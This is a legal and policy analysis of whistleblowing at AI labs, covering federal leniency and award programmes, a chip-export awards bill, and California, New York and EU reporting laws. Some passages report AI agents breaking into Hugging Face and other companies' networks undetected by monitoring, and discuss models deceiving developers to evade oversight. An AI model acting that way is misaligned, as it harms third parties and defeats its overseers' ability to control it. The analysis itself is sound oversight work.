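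Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to obstruction and two other crimes after cheating on diesel emissions tests. Employees had deleted documents after learning that they would soon be told to preserve them. The usual cautionary example for prosecutors is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. A jury convicted it in 2002 over shredding documents about its client Enron, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. That case involved a different obstruction law, but it shows that an obstruction conviction can depend on proof of intent.

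### Prosecutors, leniency and awards for each offence

The office that prosecutes a lab would depend on the offence. Stellmach and colleagues expect the Criminal Division's old Fraud Section, renamed the White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section in August 2026, to keep handling securities fraud and insider trading cases. The CEP applies to criminal cases whichever of these offices brings them.

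Awards vary much more. The Department of Justice page for the pilot lists eight subject areas, which include sanctions offences and fraud against the United States but not investor fraud or export-control violations. The Treasury runs a separate programme that pays 10% to 30% of the penalties in sanctions cases above $1 million. The last column of the table shows whether a case could exceed $1 million, counted as forfeiture for the pilot and as penalties for the SEC and Treasury.

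| Conduct | Who prosecutes | Does the CEP apply? | Award programme | Could the case pass $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with a dangerous capability | Nobody | No, because there is no offence | None | No |
| Misleading investors | White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section or a US Attorney's Office | Yes | SEC | Yes |
| Lying to a federal agency | Usually a US Attorney's Office | Yes | None for the lie alone | Rarely, unless prosecutors also prove fraud |
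| Fraud in a government contract | National Fraud Enforcement Division; the Civil Division handles civil suits | Yes, but not to civil suits | False Claims Act | Yes, though that law sets no such minimum |
| Export-control violation | National Security Division and US Attorneys' Offices | Yes | None dedicated to export controls | Yes, as with Cadence |
| Sanctions violation | National Security Division and US Attorneys' Offices | Yes | Treasury, or the pilot if no other programme applies | Yes |
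| Destroying records | The office handling the related case | Yes | None for the destruction alone | Rarely, because deleting files seldom earns money |

The pilot adds little in any of these rows. In contract fraud cases, the False Claims Act usually rules out an award from the pilot. The pilot could cover an export case if it also involved sanctions or customs fraud. An employee who reported that a lab had lied to a federal agency and deleted the evidence might help prosecutors convict several executives and still receive nothing, because neither crime necessarily leads to forfeiture.

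### Investigations of AI developers in 2025 and 2026

No federal criminal charge against a frontier developer had become public by early December 2026, so how these offences would apply to a lab is still hypothetical. The lack of public charges is weak evidence about what prosecutors are examining, because criminal investigations are usually secret.

Most of the public inquiries have come from state officials and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). California opened an investigation in September after the Hugging Face attack and announced on 1 October that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident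 notices* (Duball) adds that reports had appeared the day before that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

A month later, Delaware's Department of Justice, a state body separate from the federal one, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. It had approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier (Karl Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

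Neither the states nor the FTC can bring federal criminal charges, but they can send what they find to federal prosecutors. Their inquiries also make some of the offences above more relevant, because a lab that answers the FTC has to do so truthfully and keep the records that the FTC may want.

A company can also lose its chance of full leniency because of an inquiry. If several governments were already examining an incident connected with the crime, the company would struggle to show that it had reported before any imminent threat of investigation. The 120-day exception may not help for long, because according to the July 2026 version of DOJ's page for the pilot, the exception is available only if the company reports before DOJ contacts it.

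Federal prosecutors have brought one case over conduct inside an AI lab, but the company was the alleged victim. They charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

### The proposal to pay for tips about chip exports

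Congress has considered a bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, that would fill one gap in the table by creating an award programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The bill covers violations involving any item under the Export Control Reform Act, not only chips.

An award under the bill would be 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. The fine would not have to reach $1 million, so a tip that led to a $600,000 fine could earn $60,000 to $180,000. The SEC's programme and the pilot would pay nothing for a case of that size. However, the Commerce Secretary could decline to pay, because the bill says only that the Secretary "may" pay an award. A qualifying SEC whistleblower has a right to be paid, although the bill's sponsors describe the SEC's programme as their model.

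The bill would also base awards on fines, whereas the pilot bases them on forfeitures. If an exporter paid a $6 million fine and forfeited $4 million, the award under the bill would be $600,000 to $1.8 million, based only on the fine. Under the pilot, if the case qualified, the award would be at most $1.2 million, based only on the forfeiture. One passage of the bill offers rewards for information that leads to forfeiture, but the passage on awards mentions only fines, so a whistleblower whose tip led agents to seize a warehouse full of smuggled chips might get nothing if no fine followed.

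The bill's list of disqualified people omits those who took part in the violation, so some smugglers whom the pilot would exclude could receive awards. Compliance and audit staff would face limits much like the pilot's, including, in most cases, a 120-day wait after an internal report. BIS would have to decide within 60 days whether a tip was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation.

The bill would let employees sue over retaliation in federal court and recover double back pay. However, it forbids retaliation against a whistleblower for reporting to an employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Secretary. A similar problem arose in *Digital Realty*, and by the Supreme Court's reasoning in that case, an employee who told only the company might have no protection.

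Supporters argue that BIS needs the help. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief by a think tank that studies AI policy, describes BIS's ability to enforce export controls as seriously lacking and predicts that the programme would pay for itself through new penalties. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each handled transactions of more than $100 million. If those reports are right, the awards could be large, but BIS can collect fines only from people and companies within its reach, which may not include smugglers in China.

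The bill had wide support but was not law in early December 2026. A House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a wtfvote.us page that tracks the bill. The Senate passed its own version without opposition on 20 May. The page then lists the Senate version as held at the desk in the House, meaning the House had received it but had not sent it to a committee.

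Supporters of the awards bill could attach it to the annual defence bill, as other chip measures may be. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three proposals expected to enter the Senate's defence bill in July, but not the awards bill. Congress renewed its interest in chip legislation in December, after testimony from Nvidia's chief executive. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) lists bills on oversight of exports, location trackers for some chips and sales of chipmaking equipment, and quotes an advocate who puts the chance that at least a couple will pass as high as 65%. That estimate may not cover the awards bill. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

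Even if the bill passes, it would mostly help employees of chip sellers, shippers and data centres. A researcher who discovers that a model can break into hospital networks still could not claim a whistleblower award.

### Rewards for reporting lies, not dangers

Suppose a researcher at a publicly traded AI lab reports that the company told investors its model had passed a safety test that it had failed, and the SEC collects a $20 million penalty. The researcher can expect an award of $2 million to $6 million. Suppose a researcher at another publicly traded lab tells the government that a model can shut down hospital networks. If the company has said nothing false about the model, that researcher gets nothing, even if the model is a far greater threat than the one that failed its safety test.

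This is reasonable because a jury can decide whether an executive lied, but no federal law sets a level at which a model becomes too dangerous, and prosecutors are poorly placed to invent one. Paying for every alarming test result would also produce a very large number of reports, since finding dangerous abilities is part of a safety researcher's job.

But the arrangement makes candour legally riskier than saying little, because a lab that publishes detailed test results and promises makes more statements that could later turn out to be false. The risk to an honest lab is small, since a mistake is not fraud, though it may still have to pay lawyers to show that it was honest. Customers, investors and government buyers also limit how little a lab can disclose, and the SEC's rules now limit Anthropic further.

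The same offences give an internal report some force even when what it describes is legal, because most of them depend on what an executive knew. If a researcher emails the chief executive a failed test result on Monday and the chief executive tells investors on Tuesday that the model passed, the email is evidence that the statement was a lie. An executive who wants to avoid this problem can correct the statement. Trying not to receive such emails is dangerous, because courts can treat someone as having known a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

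## The AI researcher as witness, suspect and informant

Most of the crimes an AI lab could commit involving a dangerous model depend on what someone at the company knew. The best evidence of that knowledge is often a test report by a researcher who wasn't thinking about prosecutors when writing it.

### What a test report proves

A report on a dangerous capability normally lists its author and recipients and records which model the researchers tested, when, under what conditions and how often it succeeded. If a report describes how a model breached a secured network in 12 of 20 attempts, and an executive later tells investors that the lab has found no such ability, prosecutors can compare the two statements and check which came first. File logs may show who opened the report, and a reply to it is stronger evidence that the person read it.

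The report alone doesn't prove that the executive lied. The researchers may have run the test with the model's safeguards off, and the executive may have meant the version that customers use. Someone on the distribution list may not have read the report. Prosecutors also generally need to show that at least one person both knew the truth and took part in the false statement. If the researcher had no part in the statement and the executive didn't know about the result, there may be no crime. Much therefore depends on whether the report reached the people who speak for the company.

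A researcher can be drawn into an investigation without having done anything wrong. A company seeking leniency must tell DOJ where its facts came from, so it will probably identify the researcher as a source. The researcher can then expect an interview with the company's lawyers, and the attorney-client privilege covering that interview belongs to the company. Federal agents may also want an interview.

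A manager who read the report faces more legal risk. If they helped prepare the false statement, the report is evidence of their intent. If they only saw the statement in the news afterwards, they are probably just a witness, unless it was their job to check what the company told investors.

### How exposure could change what researchers test and write

A manager who worries about being named can avoid this by not commissioning the test. They can also ask for a spoken briefing, send the results only to the lawyers, or have "can breach hospital networks" changed to "shows improved performance on security tasks". Each of these steps makes it harder to prosecute anyone later and harder for the lab to notice that it has built something dangerous.

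Researchers have different interests, because an honest author is safer when a plain, dated report has reached the right people. It proves that they gave a warning, whereas a vague report lets others claim they never did. The prospect of an award also gives researchers a reason to keep good records, since a whistleblower has to show what they knew and when they told the company. So the pressure to write less falls mainly on managers, who usually decide what researchers test and who reads the results.

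The number of readers matters too, because each one is a possible whistleblower. If every reader independently has the same chance of going to the government, then

chance that at least one reports = 1 − (1 − chance for each reader)^(number of readers)

If each reader has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three readers, 26% with six and 64% with twenty. In the earlier bribery example, disclosure became cheaper than silence at about 26%, which a company with the same costs would reach with six readers. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that readers decide independently, although colleagues influence one another. Still, the chance rises with each additional reader, so a guilty manager would want a short distribution list, and a company that has already circulated an internal report widely would be unwise to rely on silence.

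Evidence from AI labs supports only part of this. Employees have said publicly that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept them from voicing concerns. They feared their employers, though, and held back criticism of the company rather than test results. The idea that managers avoid tests or soften reports because DOJ might learn their names is inferred from the incentives.

There are also signs that labs will put embarrassing facts in writing. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a report showing that its monitoring had failed to flag what its agents were doing, and that Anthropic disclosed that its models had run without the safety monitoring used on public versions. These admissions are useful, but the Hugging Face attack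 was already public when OpenAI's part in it came out, so they show little about what labs do with findings that no outsider knows about. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the evaluations labs publish may not represent how they use their models.

The effect of awards on AI researchers also has to be inferred, because no AI lab employee is publicly known to have received one. The evidence that money prompts reports comes from other industries. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes Omed Assefi, a senior Antitrust Division official, describing a "frenzy" of new reports in the programme's first eight months. Assefi has an obvious reason to praise the programme. Also, an employee involved in price-fixing knows about a crime, which most AI safety researchers do not.

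### What AI employees have done

In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have indefinitely barred people from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

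OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns.

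Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal conduct, and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reports that they wanted anonymous ways to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and outside organisations, and protection for people who spoke out after those channels had failed.

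The following month, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised employees for raising concerns with federal regulators and had made them give up their right to whistleblower compensation, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relies on a Washington Post report. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had tried to remove in advance the financial incentive to report securities fraud. AIWI knows of no public outcome of the complaint.

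OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 is harder to interpret. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and had raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI says that it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections. The timing is suspicious but does not establish retaliation, and no public evidence settles which account is right. Whichever is right, the dismissal may deter her colleagues from raising objections of their own.

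The most widely read resignation statement came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views when Axios interviewed him (*Scoop*, 2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

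Coxon's resignation shows that a researcher may have a good reason to leave over safety but no evidence of a crime to give prosecutors. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, which suggests that fear does not keep everyone at AI labs quiet. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

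Other employees have made their concerns public. Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay in February 2026, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*. A Google DeepMind researcher tried to stop a deal with the Pentagon, then quit and published the reasons in Transformer. In July, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to pace AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

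Known reports to government agencies are much rarer. Besides the SEC complaint, Longterm Wiki describes a report to the Federal Trade Commission by Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, about harmful images from the company's Copilot Designer tool. None of these people is publicly known to have gone to federal prosecutors. Tips to DOJ are confidential, so the comparison with public statements exaggerates the difference. But most of the known complaints concern lawful risks or product decisions, so prosecutors would have been an odd choice.

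### What the labs promise employees who report

OpenAI's reporting policy is the most detailed of those the leading US labs have published. The Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) divides complaints into misconduct, which includes fraud and intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies, and AI safety concerns, which include "emerging risk from new model capabilities". Employees can report both types anonymously through its Integrity Line hotline, but OpenAI handles the two differently.

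When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and then assigns an investigator. It updates the employee within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. When an employee raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the concern to senior leadership or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review, but tells the employee when it has ended.

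The difference is defensible, since experts can disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is. But it means a researcher who reports expense fraud can expect a more definite response than one who reports that a model can break into a power company.

OpenAI's policy lets employees report to law enforcement, regulators or Congress without telling the company first, and points them to the California Attorney General's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". Leaks to the media still count as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) adds that confidentiality agreements forbid revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The company therefore promises employees much less protection for going to the public, which they have done repeatedly, than for going to prosecutors, which they are not known to have done.

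A researcher also has to be careful about keeping evidence. OpenAI treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law", an exception that an employee would probably need a lawyer to apply. Under DOJ's pilot, information does not qualify for an award if the whistleblower broke criminal law to get it.

Anthropic has published less. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* found that the company had no public whistleblower policy but planned to share more. Anthropic has since published a policy for breaches of the safety framework. A review by AIWI finds that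 this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other violations, including those of law, under policies it has not published. A researcher who thought Anthropic had misled investors would have to consult the unpublished policies.

Google's code of conduct covers suspected violations of the code, other company policies or the law. Employees can report these through a helpline, and can also report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. Complaints about the chief executive or other top managers can be mailed to the audit committee of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation. These provisions suit a report of fraud, but they do not obviously cover a dangerous model that breaks no rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*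 (2025) reports that xAI told the institute it had a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public.

Employees may be unable to enforce any of these promises. AIWI warns that internal policies do not create legal rights unless they explicitly say so, and that US technology companies usually reserve the power to dismiss people at will. It also cites research by Kohn and others finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. Most whistleblowers seem to start inside the company, however, so this figure doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside.

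### One finding, three cases

Suppose that on day 0 a researcher at a listed AI lab tells the head of research and a senior executive that a model can breach secured networks. On day 90 the researcher considers going to the government. The outcome they can expect depends almost entirely on what the company did in between.

| What the company did on day 30 | Whom it must name to earn leniency | Who can claim an award | What it gains by reporting first |
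|---|---|---|---|
| Made no false statement | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing from DOJ |
| Told investors that it had found no such capability | Everyone involved in the statement, with the researcher as a source of facts | The researcher, or another reader who took no part, from the SEC | A promised declination, though the SEC can still act |
| Told the Defense Department the same thing under a contract | Everyone involved in the statement, with the researcher as a source of facts | The first eligible person to sue under the False Claims Act | Probably a declination, but not protection from a civil suit |

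If there is only the finding, there is no crime, so the company has no suspects to name and no prosecution to avoid. The researcher can still warn the government on day 90 but cannot receive an award. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for such a warning would have any legal recourse, although some newer state laws cover it.

In their own, similar example, a lab finds that a model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public statements. They consider it highly uncertain whether the lab has broken the law, though an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster. The case is much clearer if the lab tells the same lie to investors.

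**The false statement to investors.** This example assumes that the executive had read the report and knew the statement was false. The company must name the executive and anyone else who drafted or approved the statement. Read literally, the rule also covers a press officer who typed it without knowing about the test. The company needs to name the head of research as a suspect only if they had some part in the statement or responsibility for it, but it would have to disclose that they received the report.

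The 120-day period in DOJ's exception starts when an employee tells the company that its statement was false. It probably does not start on day 0, because the report describes a dangerous model and not misconduct. If the researcher tells the company on day 31, the company has until day 151 at the latest, even if the researcher goes to DOJ in the meantime. If the researcher instead goes straight to DOJ on day 90, the company cannot use the exception and can hope only for near-miss treatment.

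The complaint on day 31 also helps the researcher. Under a policy like OpenAI's, they should have an update by about day 61, so by day 90 they would have some idea whether the company was taking the complaint seriously. The SEC has its own 120-day rule, which treats a tip sent by day 151 as if the researcher had sent it on day 31. They would then keep their place even if the company or a colleague had gone to the SEC on day 80. If the SEC collected $40 million, the award would be $4 million to $12 million.

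The researcher's job may be an obstacle to an award. The SEC, like the pilot, generally makes compliance staff wait 120 days before they can claim one, and a company might argue that someone who checks models against its safety framework does compliance work. That argument seems weak for a person who tests software, but the SEC did not write its rules with such jobs in mind.

If the company reports to DOJ first, it can avoid a prosecution that would have cost at least $30 million in the earlier example with a $50 million base fine. Telling only the SEC would be unwise, because DOJ might not count that as a voluntary disclosure. The 120-day exception covers tips to DOJ, so if the researcher goes to the SEC instead, the company would have to show that it reported before DOJ knew of the misconduct and before an investigation was imminent.

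Suppose the lab's contract with the Defense Department requires it to tell the department about any test in which a model breaches a secured network, and on day 30 a manager falsely certifies that there was none. The company must name the manager and everyone else involved in the certificate. The researcher's award would come from a False Claims Act suit, not from DOJ's whistleblower pilot.

Waiting until day 90 is riskier in this version. Generally only the first person to sue over a fraud can claim a share, and complaining internally does not count as suing. If a colleague who read the same report sues on day 70, the researcher may get nothing. A competing suit is plausible, since Sidley notes that DOJ reported a historically high number of whistleblower suits in January 2026. If the government lost $10 million and recovered three times that, a successful whistleblower's share would be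 $4.5 million to $9 million.

The company has its own deadline. A court can reduce the damages from three times the government's loss to two if the company cooperated fully and told the government everything it knew within 30 days of learning of the violation and before any action had begun. If the company knew the certificate was false when the manager signed it, that period ended on day 60. If the government lost $10 million, missing the deadline could cost the company another $10 million.

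A declination is also less certain than in the investor case. Many federal contracts require a contractor with credible evidence of fraud to tell the agency's inspector general. A disclosure to DOJ probably still counts as voluntary, but the Justice Manual's stricter definition leaves some doubt. The company should tell both offices at once and not rely on the more generous reading.

### The researcher who approved the statement

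If the executive emails the investor statement to the researcher on day 29 and the researcher replies that it looks fine, the company must name the researcher as someone involved in the misconduct. The researcher's report from day 0, which had been proof that they warned the company, becomes evidence that they knew the statement was false when they approved it.

A researcher suspected of fraud over a false statement may still have a defence. If they thought the statement referred to the public version of the model, and tests had shown that its safeguards worked, they made a mistake and did not commit fraud. If they knew it was false but feared for their job, prosecutors might sympathise, though ordinary pressure from a manager does not excuse fraud.

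Whether the researcher could claim an award depends on the programme. The SEC could pay someone who approved a lie but did not plan it, unless they had been convicted of a related crime, though it could reduce the award. DOJ's pilot would exclude the researcher for meaningful participation unless their role was minimal, and a one-line reply from the company's leading expert on the test probably isn't minimal. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce the share paid to someone who planned and started the fraud, and anyone convicted over it gets nothing.

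Leniency for the company would not protect the researcher because, as A&O Shearman notes, the Corporate Enforcement Policy applies only to companies. The company earns its declination partly by giving DOJ the researcher's name. The researcher's best chance of avoiding charges may be to reach prosecutors first, through a lawyer, and seek a non-prosecution agreement. The company could then lose its declination, as with the manager in the bribery example.

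All of this can depend on the researcher's reply on day 29. If they had answered that the statement contradicted their report, they would be the main witness against anyone who sent the statement out anyway, and could probably claim a whistleblower award.

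## Reporting laws written for AI developers

Federal prosecutors can't act on a dangerous capability that involves no crime, but lawmakers can require AI developers to report it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover some dangers as well as violations, though none of these laws pays whistleblowers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
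| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
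| Who is protected from retaliation | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Nobody under this law | Employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations |
| Awards | None | None | None |

### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack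 or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

Developers must report a critical safety incident, which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

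Deception is the only item that requires no harm, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Large developers also have duties when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

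SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Federal fraud law generally requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so a lab that misleads the public about a danger may break California's law without committing a federal crime. But only large developers face the financial penalty, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

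New York copied most of these definitions and duties in its RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The new office can also write rules that require more reporting, which could eventually include reports of capabilities.

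### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the AI Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act, left that date unchanged. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

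A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

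The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what companies volunteer. In serious cases, it can ask the company to withdraw the model. A company can also be fined for giving the office inaccurate information.

### Whether a lab must report a capability it finds in testing

Suppose a model breaches secured networks, but only inside a large lab's own test environment. No one is harmed, so this is not a critical safety incident under California or New York law. Whether the lab has to tell anyone depends mostly on what it does with the model next. The table covers this case and two others in which something has gone wrong.

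| What happens | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The lab tests the model and shelves it | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The lab uses the model internally | In the next quarterly summary, if the lab has assessed the catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| The lab releases the model | In the risk summaries it publishes at release | In the report to the AI Office before release |
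| The model deceives the lab's monitoring during ordinary work | An incident, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not an incident unless it causes harm or a breach |
| The model breaks into another company's network, with no injuries | Probably not an incident | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

A large developer's quarterly summary must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a lab that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The penalty for breaking its own published safety framework narrows this gap, because the framework must explain how the lab assesses dangerous capabilities and internal use. But the lab writes that framework and can leave itself much choice about what to test.

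In Europe the main gap comes before release. The Act's text, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The code's safety section, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, is broader and commits companies to assessing risks throughout development. But the code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Act to a company that hasn't signed.

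The last row resembles the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from the attack have come to light, so SB 53 probably did not require an incident report. It would have required one if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law does not require a report just because monitoring fails to notice an attack.

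California's legislators wrote that timely incident reports would help the government respond to the emergence of advanced capabilities that might threaten the public. Their definition of an incident serves that purpose poorly, because most incidents become reportable only after someone has been hurt.

### Which employees the laws protect

SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's AI rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The researcher who tested the network-breaching model would probably qualify, even if the lab had done nothing illegal.

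If such an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can temporarily block the retaliation during the case, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

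An employee who reports a danger is protected only if the report goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague who works on safety and has the power to investigate. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services aren't covered, although that agency receives the company's own incident reports. Reports to federal prosecutors are covered, though the prosecutors may be unable to act on them.

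Critics say the law protects too few people. An early draft would have protected contractors as well as employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The California Legislature's analysis for the Senate vote, *SB 53*, dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025, less than a month before the governor signed the bill.

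The best defence of SB 53 is that it covers reports of catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken. California's general whistleblower statute protects nearly all workers, but only if they report a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important gap in existing protection. The institute expected the early draft of SB 53 to help fill the gap, but thought the bill so narrow that more protection would still be useful. Its example was a model that provides extremely effective help with conventional explosives. The final law doesn't list that danger either, even if it could kill hundreds of people.

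Both sides are right about different employees. SB 53 gave safety testers real protection but did very little for an engineer on another team who stumbles on the same result, because the general statute protects that engineer only if the lab has broken a law. The legislators could have avoided this gap by copying Illinois, which protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's general labour law offers similar protection, so the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower provisions matters less than it seems.

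The EU's channel is open to more people. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report harmful practices or violations, anonymously and in any EU language. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months.

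EU law has prohibited retaliation for reporting violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute warns that some member states may be slow to apply the protection. According to AIWI, the protection covers people whose contracts fall under EU law, so it is of little use to most staff in San Francisco. They could still use the reporting tool, but would depend mainly on its confidentiality.

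### The two federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley's bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors nationwide. It would cover reports of AI-related violations of federal law, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security. Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

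An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. The company could not use a confidentiality agreement or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away.

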